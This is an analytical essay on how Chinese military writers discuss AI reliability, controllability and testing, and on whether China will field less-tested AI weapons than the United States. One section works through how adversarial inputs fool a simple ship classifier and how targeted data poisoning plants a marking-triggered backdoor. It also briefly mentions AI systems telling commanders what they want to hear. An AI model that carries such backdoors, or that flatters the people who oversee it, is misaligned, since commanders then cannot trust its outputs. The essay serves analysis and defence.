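# Chinese military writings on AI reliability, controllability and battlefield risk

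## Who writes about military AI in China, and with what authority

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Its roughly two million soldiers owe their loyalty to the Party, not the Chinese state. The Central Military Commission (CMC), chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the PLA, and since 2017 the Party constitution has given the CMC chairman authority over all major military decisions (Wirth 2025, *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’*). Several offices under the CMC have responsibilities relevant to artificial intelligence. The Equipment Development Department oversees procurement and related research and testing. The Science and Technology Commission advises on weapons development, and the Political Work Department runs personnel, political education and propaganda, including the military press.

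Purges have unsettled the top of this structure, and people inside the PLA who write about its weaknesses do so amid that upheaval. Zhang Youxia, a CMC vice chairman with longstanding personal ties to Xi, had been purged by February 2026. That month, Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* (2026) linked the purge to the military's preparations for 2027. Western newspapers' explanations ranged from old corruption to leaked nuclear secrets, according to a summary from Marine Corps University.

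Chinese military writers divide the PLA's modernization into three overlapping phases: mechanization (机械化); informatization (信息化), which means networks, sensors and precision strike; and intelligentization (智能化), the use of AI and related technologies throughout the force. PLA strategists were already describing warfare in these terms when Kania (2017) testified to a US congressional commission in *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. In October of that year, Xi told the Party Congress to speed the process up. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who served on the CMC's staff, called it a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Bresnick (2024) cites this phrase in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* as typical of official hopes.

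The form an intelligentized war would take is less settled. *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, a Japanese study by Iida (2020), summarizes forecasts from the Chinese debate in which commanders and AI make decisions together, unmanned systems do most of the fighting, and people move to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns. The Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized warfare as "visible on the horizon", and Wirth judged in 2025 that the term had not yet become a programmatic formula. The official strategy documents still direct the PLA to prepare for "informationised local war". The Taiwanese analysts Chai and Hsieh (2024), in *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*, think the PLA may rewrite that guideline as its AI improves.

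Chinese officers, military academics and defence engineers have written thousands of commentaries and articles on military AI. Much of the writing is enthusiastic, but many authors also warn of weapons that malfunction, escape human control or can be deceived by an enemy. How much can we learn from these warnings about the evidence the PLA will demand before it fields an intelligent weapon? And do they give us reason to doubt the American assumption that China will accept less rigorous assurance than the United States does?

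### The army's newspaper

*PLA Daily* (解放军报) is the CMC's newspaper, in print since 1 January 1956. State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026) reports that the paper belongs to the PLA News Communication Centre, which is part of the Political Work Department's system, and that its editors work under military rules on promotion, political security and secrecy. In a December 2025 letter, Xi reminded the staff that the paper belongs to the Party and serves the military. Official rules call for a subscription in every squad. In 2025 the paper printed more than 2,600 editorials, commentaries and theoretical articles on Xi's thinking and the Party's political and military agenda, about seven a day.

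An article that gets through this system is at least acceptable to the people who run it, but that is far from making it policy. Analysts of Chinese propaganda rank articles fairly precisely by how much authority they carry. Godwin and Miller (2013) describe this ranking in *China’s Forbearance Has Limits*, a study of how Beijing signals threats. At *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, editorials (社论) and, one level lower, commentator articles (本报评论员文章) give the position of the paper and by extension of the Central Committee. Signed articles and ordinary reporting do not. Editorials and commentator articles in *PLA Daily* represent that newspaper as an institution, but Godwin and Miller rank them a step or more below their counterparts in *People's Daily*.

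Godwin and Miller built the scheme for foreign crises, in which Beijing deliberately escalates its wording, so it will sort essays on machine learning less neatly. The basic distinction still applies, and a colonel's name on an essay indicates that the views are the colonel's.

Analysts also use signed essays to try out ideas. In February 2025, they introduced the notion of "battlefield execution" (战场执行) in the paper's Military Forum column, which returned to it in June 2026. Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* treats the articles as a sign that the PLA still sees deficiencies in its joint operations. That interpretation is plausible even if the concept has not become doctrine and never does.

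Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, was asked on 11 March 2026 about American military use of AI, and warned against letting algorithms hold the power of life and death. Tencent News carried his remarks under the headline *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Military uses of AI should remain under human direction, and loss of control should be prevented"). Jiang spoke for the ministry, unlike the essayists in Military Forum. But he was discussing American conduct, so his statement is poor evidence of how China tests its own weapons.

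### Academies, universities and engineers

The Academy of Military Sciences (军事科学院) is the PLA's highest research body in its field. Peking University's *军事科学院简介* (2021), a short profile, describes it as a think tank for the Party leadership and the CMC, with research in more than sixty disciplines from strategy and weapons technology to military medicine. Its standing comes from its place in the PLA's hierarchy of military thought. Wirth places the Party leader's own military theory at the top, followed by the CMC's strategic guidelines and then the operational concepts for winning a war, which the PLA's research institutes, above all the academy, keep developing. An academy author may therefore be close to the people who draft doctrine, or be one of them.

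The academy is also one of the two organizers of *China Military Science* (中国军事科学), alongside the national military science society. The distributor Oriprobe advertises the journal's papers as long and high-level in its catalogue. An essay there has more room for argument than one in *PLA Daily*, and its author's institution probably matters more to its authority than the journal's name.

The PLA's National Defense University, which educates senior officers, covers some of the same subjects as the academy. Both institutions have published a book called *The Science of Military Strategy* (战略学), the academy in 2013 and the university in 2020. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*, a US Air Force translation series, presents the 2020 text as a capstone document on current Chinese strategy. Such books deserve more weight than any single article, but the two institutions'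 books differ despite sharing a title, which is a good reason not to call either one "the" doctrine.

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is the PLA's engineering university, and its journal, *National Defense Technology* (国防科技), publishes a good deal of the argument about AI. In Bresnick's collection of 59 journal articles on the obstacles to military AI, NUDT was the most common author affiliation, with 14, and *National Defense Technology* was the most common journal, with nine articles. Arms-industry research institutes came next, with six affiliations for the Northwest Institute of Mechanical and Electrical Engineering and five for a data-link laboratory of the state electronics group CETC. The more technical articles appear in journals such as *Aerodynamic Missile Journal* and *Measurement & Control Technology*.

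An engineer at one of these institutes has almost no political authority, but may know far more than a strategist in *PLA Daily* about whether a target-recognition network works under jamming. Bresnick cautions, however, that even authors inside the PLA can be unaware of its newest systems or barred from discussing them. Some engineers also have influence that a byline does not show. Kania described expert groups, including one at CMC level on intelligent unmanned systems, through which academics and industry researchers appeared to advise on research and development. Readers therefore have to judge separately how much an author knows and for whom the author speaks, because well-informed authors often have little authority, and vice versa.

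### Why a signed article is not doctrine

The PLA has released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare or on precisely how AI fits into them. Bresnick adds that definitions of the term remain deliberately vague.

The PLA does have doctrine. An "Outline of Joint Operations" took effect on a trial basis in November 2020. Officials confirmed that it exists but did not release the text, so Wirth has to infer its contents from context and scattered statements. If the PLA has written rules for AI in combat, outsiders have probably not seen those either. A signed article cannot substitute for the missing text, because its author may be arguing for a rule that the PLA adopted years ago or has already rejected.

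Frankness in such articles is not a sign of dissent either. Before the reforms that began in 2015, authors in professional journals and official media openly criticized the PLA's commanders with the slogans "two inabilities", "three whethers" and "five incapables". The last of these meant that commanders could not judge a situation, understand their superiors' directives, decide in time, deploy troops properly or cope with the unexpected. Party leaders shared the worry, and Xi then reorganized the command structure. Warnings about AI seem at least partly to continue this tolerated self-criticism. The precedent also gives some reason to take them seriously, since the leadership set out to fix the problems described in the earlier complaints.

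Wirth and Bresnick differ on how to read Chinese publications. Wirth treats Chinese analyses and media reports mainly as a way to communicate with the Party leadership or on its behalf. Bresnick argues that journal authors write for other Chinese specialists and are unlikely to deliberately mislead them about technology, though censorship and self-censorship may distort which articles appear. Wirth's view fits *PLA Daily*, whose staff describe their work as guiding opinion, but it is much less convincing for a paper on missile sensors in an engineering journal with a small domestic readership.

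### The vocabulary and its translation

*Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is the closest thing in English to a Chinese glossary of the subject. The CISS working group included two NUDT professors and two retired senior colonels who had taught or done research at the National Defense University. The group defines an intelligent weapon as one with some capacity to make its own decisions and to recognize, track and attack targets. The weapon need not be fully autonomous, and people should keep the ability to intervene. The group assembled this definition from twenty years of Chinese scholarship, which suggests that it had no official one to use.

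Four properties of AI systems come up again and again in the Chinese writings.

| Property | Chinese term | Usual engineering sense | Definition by CISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 可靠性 | The system performs its function consistently under stated conditions | The system works as intended under varied conditions, resists attack to some degree and has a fallback for severe failures |
| Robustness | 鲁棒性 | Performance holds up when conditions change or an enemy interferes | No separate entry |
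| Controllability | 可控性 | People can direct, correct or stop the system | Human judgment enters at every stage from research to use; people can suspend or terminate the system, and a human remains responsible |
| Explainability | 可解释性 | People can find out why the system produced a given output | The system gives understandable reasons for its decisions, which need not show that the decision was the best one |

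Because the CISS definition of reliability includes resistance to attack, a Chinese author who calls a weapon unreliable may mean that it is vulnerable to jamming or poisoned training data, which an American engineer would call a robustness or security problem. The CISS definition of controllability is even broader. It covers whether the operator can abort a strike, which an American tester might also ask, and who is accountable for the strike afterwards.

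Assurance consists of the tests, records and procedures that justify confidence that a system will work as intended in the conditions of its use. It describes the evidence about a weapon rather than the weapon itself, so a drone can be reliable even if nobody has the evidence to show it. The PLA's nearest term is testing and evaluation (试验鉴定), which has its own rules and institutions. English translations sometimes also use "assurance" for 保障, the PLA's everyday word for support. When Kania writes that ground robots may take on "logistics assurance and support", the phrase refers to supplies.

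The most misleading term in translation is 安全, which means both safety, or freedom from accidental harm, and security, or protection against an adversary. CISS's own glossary contains both translations. In one passage drawn from China's 2022 paper to the United Nations on autonomous weapons, acceptable systems are those that people use "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably". In another passage from the same paper, the systems should be "secure, reliable, manageable". The Chinese behind both is almost certainly the stock formula 安全、可靠、可控, so "safely" and "secure" translate one word, and "controllably" and "manageable" another. A reader who saw only the second version could mistake a statement about accidents and human control for one about hacking and administration.

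The term 可解释性 causes a milder form of the same problem. Many English-speaking researchers call a model interpretable if people can follow its inner workings, and explainable if it, or a second tool, can give reasons for an output after the fact. The Chinese term covers both. The CISS definition is closer to explainability, but an engineer who complains of weak 可解释性 in a neural network may well mean that nobody can see inside it, and a tool that produces plausible reasons would not solve that problem.

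The term "intelligentization" has no fixed English form. Wirth writes "intelligentised" and Kania at one point uses "intelligencized", so a search for one spelling misses work that uses another. The US Air Force used an automated translation engine to produce its English version of the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*, so that version can't replace the Chinese text in an argument that depends on the difference between safety and security.

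## The case that China will field less-tested AI weapons

In its 2021 final report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise on keeping a technological lead, predicted that Russia and China would probably test their AI weapons less rigorously than the United States does. The prediction appears in the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. Bresnick cites this chapter as the American view and says that Chinese experts' misgivings about AI contradict it.

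The commission reached four judgments:

1. Properly designed and tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war, provided a human commander or operator authorizes their use.
2. Existing Pentagon procedures can ensure that the United States fields safe and reliable AI weapons and uses them lawfully.
3. "There is little evidence that U.S. competitors have equivalent rigorous procedures" to ensure responsible design and lawful use.
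4. The United States should not support a global ban on such weapons.

The American benchmark was mainly a 2012 Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons. As NSCAI described it, senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before it enters service, and the weapon must be tested again if the way it operates changes. Military lawyers also review new weapons and advise commanders on strikes. Neither Russia nor China had published anything comparable, and the commission wrote that their processes are "secret, if they exist at all".

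The commission also had a theory of why standards would slip. As winning came to depend more on AI, states would feel pressure to field new and untested systems quickly, and to prefer designs that react faster and leave people less time to intervene. It concluded that Russia and China were "likely to field AI-enabled systems that have undergone less rigorous TEVV" than comparable American ones. (TEVV stands for test and evaluation, verification and validation.)

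The chapter's evidence of under-testing is about Russia, citing its history of deploying risky weapons and the poor performance of its unmanned ground vehicles in Syria. The commission also pointed to China's pursuit of autonomy across many systems and its exports of armed drones that their maker advertises as autonomous, but neither shows how much testing the PLA does.

The commission also opposed a ban on autonomous weapons partly because it distrusted China. It expected Russian and Chinese promises to be "empty ones", so it thought a treaty would mostly restrain countries that obey international law. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, also identified this distrust as a reason the commission rejected binding limits. The commission's other objections were that states had not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon and that verification would require foreign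 inspectors to see the weapons' code at short notice.

The commission was less dismissive of promises about nuclear weapons. It wanted Russia and China to pledge that only humans would authorize a nuclear launch, and argued that such a pledge could be stabilizing even though nobody could verify it. The two positions are compatible if states have much less to gain from automating a nuclear launch than from autonomous weapons, but the commission didn't say so explicitly.

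### The argument by premises

The case is stronger if we combine the commission's reasoning with what others have written about Chinese politics and the PLA. It then goes roughly like this:

- China's military sees AI as a chance to overtake the United States.
- Its leaders therefore reward speed.
- No free press, independent court or elected legislature punishes them when a weapon fails.
- So China will accept more risk than the United States when it fields AI weapons.

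This argument about incentives is reasonable, but its conclusion follows only if thorough testing would slow China down noticeably and nobody inside the system punishes failure effectively.

### Overtaking on the curve

The usual evidence for Chinese ambition is Liu Guozhi's "rare opportunity" remark, which the state broadcaster CCTV reported in October 2017. Liu, who directed the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, saw a chance for the PLA to 弯道超车, or "overtake [competitors] on the curve" in Bresnick's translation. The idiom describes a driver who can't pass on the straight but may get a chance at a bend. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) translates the idiom more freely as seizing the opportunity to "change paradigms" and quotes Liu's warning: "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

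Kania's account of the PLA's recent history explains the appeal. The PLA fell behind during the information-technology revolution and feared that AI would open another "generational gap" with the US military. In 2025 Fu Wanjuan, a professor at NUDT, was still writing of using AI to create a new generational gap with the armed forces of developed countries, this time in China's favour.

Liu's remark is good evidence of motive, but it concerns when to compete and does not directly bear on how much to test. An army could try to overtake on the curve by spending more, reorganizing faster or inventing better tactics.

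Chinese confidence is also easy to overstate. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the Chinese military believed it was losing the AI competition. China's 2019 defence white paper, which Kania (2020) quotes, warned of "technology surprise" and a growing generation gap. NSCAI, meanwhile, thought China could surpass the United States in AI within a decade.

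Believing that it is behind probably doesn't make a military more careful, on balance. A military that expects to lose a conventional race has more reason to gamble on a new technology, although it also faces a stronger opponent who will exploit any weapon that doesn't work. The premise still holds if we restate it to say that the military is motivated by a mixture of hope and fear, and fear may be the better reason to expect haste.

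### Orders to hurry

Xi has called for faster military development. In his report to the October 2022 Party Congress, he mentioned intelligentization three times and promised to build a world-class military more quickly, according to Takagi (2025). In March 2025, he told military delegates to the national legislature to "accelerate the development of new quality combat power". Major General Lu Yuanchen, a political officer in the Central Theater Command's ground forces, said this meant strengthening research in fields such as AI and big data.

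Both 2025 statements, and Fu's, appear in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organization RAND. The study covers more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-linked journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025, along with officers' public statements. Many of the articles are about using AI to speed up "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it, and one general wrote of "instant kills".

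These sources show what leaders ask for, but not that officers who field a weapon early are promoted ahead of those who hold it back for more trials. There is some reason to doubt that they are. Heath (2025) argues in *The Chinese Military's Doubtful Combat Readiness* that the PLA remains focused on upholding Party rule rather than on preparing for war. According to Asia Times (2025)'s summary of the report, the PLA promotes people for loyalty over merit, favours ideological training over realistic combat training, and centralizes decisions in a way that makes it hard to adapt on the battlefield.

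If Heath is right, there is less reason to think that officers are racing to deploy AI. But that offers little reassurance about testing, because an officer who owes their career to loyalty has an obvious incentive to report a successful trial when the chairman has asked for progress.

The Party's concern with control could also make it wary of autonomy. Mark Metcalf, a retired US naval officer who lectures at the University of Virginia, made this argument in an interview that The Decoder cites, saying that if the PLA hands a weapon to an algorithm, "worst case, then the party loses control". So the same political system could plausibly produce both strict limits on what a weapon may do by itself and unreliable reports on how well it works.

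Haste isn't unique to China either, since the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts speed first. To argue that China will field less-tested weapons than the United States, proponents have to show that China is in a greater hurry or has weaker checks on the effects of hurrying, and they have a better case for the weaker checks.

### Who punishes a failure?

The premise about press, courts and legislature is factually hard to dispute, since all three answer to the Party in China. A Chinese newspaper can't expose a failed missile trial without official approval, and no opposition legislator can hold up funding. Bresnick notes that openly criticizing the PLA's capabilities can damage a Chinese author's career. NSCAI, by contrast, treated openness as part of the case that the United States is rigorous. It noted that the Red Cross had listed the United States among only eight countries that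 had shared their rules for reviewing the legality of new weapons.

But the Party leadership can punish failure without public scrutiny by dismissing or imprisoning those responsible, as the recent purges of senior officers show. It also has a large stake in weapons that work, because losing a war over Taiwan would be a disaster for Xi even if journalists could not report the cause.

Superiors can only punish failures that they hear about, and harsh penalties may even teach subordinates to hide bad results. The PLA also lacks recent combat experience, so war doesn't regularly expose what the trials missed. A more defensible premise is therefore that failures in China come to light late. If so, Chinese leaders may field a defective weapon because they believe it works, not because they have decided to accept more risk. This matters for policy because better information could correct a mistaken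 belief but would do little to change a deliberate choice.

### No evidence of rigour and evidence of no rigour

NSCAI judged that there is little evidence of rigorous procedures among competitors. People can easily mistake this for a claim that China lacks such procedures, and the commission itself goes some way toward that claim by forecasting less rigorous testing.

How much the silence should count depends on how likely a careful PLA would be to publish its rules. Suppose we start with even odds that the PLA is careful or careless, and that a careless PLA would never publish. Silence then raises the probability of carelessness from 50% to about 91% if a careful PLA would publish 90% of the time, but only to about 53% if it would publish 10% of the time. These figures are illustrative, but China looks much closer to the second case, since the PLA hasn't released even its basic outline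 for joint operations.

Specialists say this opacity extends well beyond testing. Stokes (2024) told a US congressional commission that China's military uses of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy". Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that no outsider can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its current forces. If analysts can't establish which systems the PLA is using, they will rarely know how it tested them.

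The commission's advice to American planners is still sensible. It warned that the United States "cannot assume" that other countries' AI weapons have been appropriately tested, and that caution is reasonable even if China's testing turns out to be excellent. A planner who wrongly trusts a Chinese drone to behave predictably could mistake a malfunction for an attack. But the warning is a precaution for when testing is unknown, and secrecy alone doesn't show that China will field less-tested weapons.

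The best direct evidence comes from Chinese authors. Several in Bresnick's collection complain that the PLA lacks standards for testing intelligent weapons, that trials cost too much, and that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every scenario it might face. These complaints are far more relevant to China than the evidence from Russian robots in Syria, and they show that informed people saw gaps in the testing system between 2020 and 2022. They don't show how the PLA responds to such gaps, since an army with immature tests may delay a weapon or rush it into service.

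The PLA is seeking AI for every domain of war, according to a summary of *China's Military AI Wish List* by Georgetown University's CSET. But this purchasing data is similarly limited, because a request for a system doesn't show what evidence the PLA will require before accepting it.

### Risking civilians and risking defeat

People who make this case often conflate two kinds of risk. NSCAI's judgment about competitors concerns responsible design and lawful use, while its later forecast concerns weapons that "may be unsafe or unreliable". A government that cares little about foreign civilians might still care a great deal about whether its missiles hit American ships.

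Kania wrote in 2017 that China might face "fewer or different" ethical or legal constraints, but added that the PLA might merely have discussed them less. The PLA has often treated international law as a tool of "legal warfare" rather than a constraint. Kania also thought the PLA might be more willing than the United States to take humans out of the loop for an advantage, even though it was probably worried about controllability.

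Weak legal restraint is mostly evidence about whether the PLA will test its weapons' ability to spare civilians, so it supports only a small part of the claim that Chinese weapons will be unreliable in combat. If the PLA gave no weight to civilian lives, it would have little reason to pay for trials of whether a drone can distinguish fighters from bystanders in a crowded street, but it would still want to know whether a missile can find its target under jamming. The two interests overlap in places, because a seeker that mistakes a ferry for a destroyer kills passengers and also wastes the missile.

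Wang and colleagues' findings fit this distinction fairly well. The PLA publications discuss scarce data, inadequate algorithms, commanders who don't understand AI, hidden backdoors, and "information cocoons" that distort decisions, all of which could lose a battle. The publications contain little about uncontrolled AI, escalation or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. If China does under-test, the gap is most likely to be in testing for behaviour that could start or widen a war, because the PLA has stronger reasons to look for ordinary combat failures.

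This evidence is only suggestive. Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles might not represent what the PLA does in practice, and some writers in Bresnick's earlier collection did worry about escalation and civilian deaths.

### The view in 2025 and 2026

In the 2020 paper for the Washington think tank Brookings, Kania warned that the Chinese military "could rush to deploy" weapons that are unsafe, untested or unreliable in real operations. Kania also found it encouraging that Chinese military scientists had begun to debate safety.

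More recently, American officials have tended to make a related claim, that China will accept fewer limits on autonomy. In March 2026, for example, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended giving more autonomy to armed drone swarms and underwater vehicles to compete with rivals such as China that could do the same, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. In one of his scenarios, the United States had 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. That same month, the Center for a New American Security's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) similarly reported that the Pentagon believes it needs the most capable AI, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors.

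Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, has argued for taking "a little bit more legal risk to reduce our physical risk", GovCIO Media reported. He was giving advice about American standards in a contest with China.

None of these statements is about how China tests its weapons. A weapon's degree of autonomy does not show how thoroughly it was tested, since even a fully autonomous drone may have gone through years of trials. Michael's dispute was with an American company, Anthropic, which held that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The RAND study comes closer to the commission's concern, since it calls the neglected topics potential PLA "blind spots", but it does not predict that China will field untested weapons.

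The commission's expectation of empty promises is also still hard to test. China supports a binding treaty on autonomous weapons only "when conditions are ripe", which leaves Beijing plenty of discretion. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) discusses this phrase. But the United States, like China, declined to join the declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain in early 2026, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

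In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported for Reuters. Even if both governments keep to this, it would not settle whether weapons are adequately tested, because an officer could approve every strike by a weapon that nobody has tested under jamming.

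## The case that Chinese experts share the worry about unreliable weapons

NSCAI expected China to field AI weapons after less testing than the United States would require. The main evidence that Chinese specialists would be uneasy about such weapons is Bresnick's survey of their journal articles. In these articles, officers, engineers and academics describe many of the faults that also worry the Pentagon, and some add that an army may fight worse with AI it can't trust. *PLA Daily* has since printed warnings too, including one in June 2026 about AI systems that give commanders the answers they want.

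### How Bresnick chose the articles

Bresnick searched a March 2023 snapshot of China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese journals, for papers from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts contained both a term for AI and a term such as "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability". After discarding irrelevant results, Bresnick read 130 articles in full. The survey concentrates on the 59 whose authors discussed obstacles to developing or fielding military AI.

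People affiliated with the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59 articles, engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation. The PLA, the arms industry and other state bodies run the journals that published more than three-quarters of the articles.

For each article, Bresnick logged the authors' concerns, the difficulties they saw in building or using AI systems, and their recommendations. Bresnick counted a recommendation as evidence of a weakness, because authors who could get into trouble for criticizing the PLA may propose a fix without naming the problem. This approach is sensible, but it will sometimes treat a routine call for more research as an admission of weakness.

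Bresnick concludes that most of the experts who discuss AI's shortcomings doubt that anyone can yet use the technology responsibly and effectively. That majority excludes 71 of the 130 articles surveyed, which did not discuss shortcomings. The search terms probably also favoured worried authors, because people who write about strategic stability are thinking about how wars start. The survey is therefore good evidence of which faults Chinese specialists write about, but much weaker evidence of how common the worry is.

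### Six kinds of complaint

One table in the survey sorts the authors' doubts by the property that AI systems lack. It lists examples but doesn't show how often each doubt occurs.

| Property | Examples listed | What the Chinese authors object to |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 8 | Machine learning is a black box. This holds back AI development, lowers trust and creates hidden dangers, above all in nuclear command and early warning |
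| Predictability | 4 | The same black box makes behaviour hard to foresee, so accidents and mistakes become more likely |
| Reliability | 3 | Autonomous weapons have reliability problems, which complicate military use and could make war between great powers more likely |
| Controllability | 2 | People may be unable to control AI completely, so its military use needs restrictions |
| Robustness and security | 2 | AI breaks down too easily, and altered inputs can deceive a neural network |
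| Bias | 1 | Image-recognition algorithms are especially prone to it |

Weak explainability and weak predictability have a common cause. An engineer can read the rules in a conventional program and work out what it will do with a new input, but a neural network has no such rules. Its behaviour depends on a huge number of numerical weights set by training. An engineer who reads them learns little about why the network classified one shape as a destroyer and another as a ferry, or how it will classify a new shape. Trials therefore matter more for a learned system than for a conventional one, even though they can't cover every situation.

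The authors disagree somewhat about how soldiers will respond to a black box. Some expect commanders to distrust recommendations they can't follow. Others fear automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output because a machine produced it. Both could easily happen in the same headquarters, because a staff officer who can't see the reasons for a recommendation has little basis for judging it and may reject good recommendations and accept bad ones.

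Authors in the survey worry about AI-enabled weapons attacking civilians or their own side, about misjudgments and false alarms, and about wars that start or widen by accident. Some note that AI can't make value judgments or tell combatants from non-combatants. Others write that sensors struggle to distinguish warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters, which would be a problem in the Taiwan Strait.

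Some of the proposed remedies conflict. Jamming can cut the link between an unmanned vehicle and its operator, and radio barely works underwater. Several authors therefore want to give these vehicles more autonomy so that they can carry on without the link, while others would rather improve the communications. More autonomy could make a vehicle more reliable but less controllable, because an operator who has lost contact with it can't correct or stop it.

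Some of the authors' criticisms are now out of date. They wrote in 2020 to 2022 that AI was "weak", meaning that it suited narrow tasks with clear boundaries and struggled with abstract concepts and independent reasoning. The best general models no longer fit that description. The complaints about opacity and deception are less dated, since today's large language models are also neural networks whose workings engineers can't simply read.

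Bresnick identifies at least one expert who explicitly urged caution in applying military AI. As a group, the experts called AI a "double-edged sword" but seemed to favour developing it, because they saw it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war. Their complaints seem to be mostly about problems to fix before AI can deliver on its promise. These complaints are still relevant to assurance, since people who want a weapon to succeed have a reason to find out whether it works. They are weaker evidence that the experts would want to avoid fielding a promising weapon.

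### How an enemy can mislead a learned system

Chinese authors in the survey say China's hypersonic missiles are effective partly because their small radar reflection, flat trajectories and faint infrared signature can confuse American radars and satellites. They worry that an enemy could also fool Chinese sensors, using camouflage and false targets.

A learned system has a further weakness, which engineers call adversarial samples: inputs that someone has altered on purpose so that the model makes a mistake. A very simple image classifier shows how this works. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

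s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The classifier labels a ship a warship if the total s is above zero and a civilian vessel otherwise. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and s is 0.5 for a particular warship.

Now an enemy who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.01, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative ones. Each change lowers the score by 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the classifier labels the picture a civilian vessel. A person would probably not notice the difference.

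If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about 0.01, a hundredth as much as in the deliberate attack. So a seeker could pass many trials in rain, haze and glare and still be easy to deceive. Testers would find this weakness only if someone on their side acted as the enemy and searched for it.

Real networks are far more complicated than this sum, but small coordinated changes can add up in much the same way. The attack is harder in the field than on a computer, because an enemy can't edit the pixels inside a Chinese missile. The enemy would have to use paint, decoys or emitters that work from several angles and distances, usually without knowing the network's weights.

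Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. If an enemy can slip altered examples into the training set, the model may learn a false rule. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and its developers may well notice. A more careful attacker teaches it one specific error, such as classifying any vessel with a certain marking as a fishing boat. The model then performs normally in trials where no vessel has the marking, but fails when the enemy paints the marking on a vessel.

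The survey warned that an adversary could contaminate training data or tamper with algorithms, and that large datasets are harder to protect. PLA-affiliated authors in *Foreign Affairs Review* (外交评论) pointed to a 2011 cyberattack on American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada as proof that even the most advanced militaries are vulnerable. Some authors added that a military often can't tell whether an enemy is already inside its networks. If so, a good trial result can be trusted only to the extent that the system has stayed secure since the trial.

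### Warnings in the army's newspaper

Engineers wrote many of the articles in Bresnick's survey for other engineers. *PLA Daily* reaches the officers who would use the systems, and its writers have repeatedly written about the limits of AI.

Rong and Hu are probably the best-informed of the Chinese experts who share the worry about unreliable weapons. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which they published in January 2025, considers what would happen to war if machines reached human-level general intelligence (AGI). Both belong to the National Defense University's College of Joint Operations. Hu Xiaofeng, who held the rank of major general, was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, and Xi signed the order for one of his military honours.

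Rong and Hu accept that AGI could reduce miscalculation by giving commanders better intelligence. But they expect it to introduce new uncertainty, which they call an "artificial intelligence fog", because it is opaque and unpredictable and nobody has experience of using it in war. Accurate predictions could also make leaders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles.

Rong and Hu's view on fielding weapons is surprisingly close to NSCAI's. They think immature AGI weapons will very likely reach the battlefield because some countries are technologically behind others. They name no country, but they go on to discuss small and medium-sized states that have bought large numbers of drones after watching recent wars, so they may not have had China in mind.

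Rong and Hu also see a dilemma in whether to let AGI fire weapons. A military that refuses makes its weapons a much weaker deterrent, but one that agrees lets machines decide who lives and dies. Rong and Hu don't resolve this, though they write that AI must remain under human control and that it will always have some bias because humans train it. They advise readers to embrace AGI boldly while staying cautious.

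Their article is about a future technology and offers little guidance on missile seekers in service today. It also seems to have been unusual. Its English translator found no visible follow-up in the PLA's discussion of AI, which moved on to practical matters such as buying and integrating systems. That fits RAND's finding that PLA publications from 2024 and 2025 contained little about uncontrolled AI.

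A more typical message is that AI should assist commanders. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) summarizes a *PLA Daily* article proposing that people plan and AI executes. Machines would analyse data and suggest actions, and human commanders would make the final decision to guard against errors from AI's "black-box nature". The article also argues that AI works within limits set by its algorithms and rarely produces anything original, whereas a commander can improvise and exploit an enemy's weakness.

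In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026), a professor at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 to measure how often it carries this message. The number of articles explicitly stating that the human commander makes the final decision or is responsible for it rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Over the same period, the number mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems grew from 967 to 2,513.

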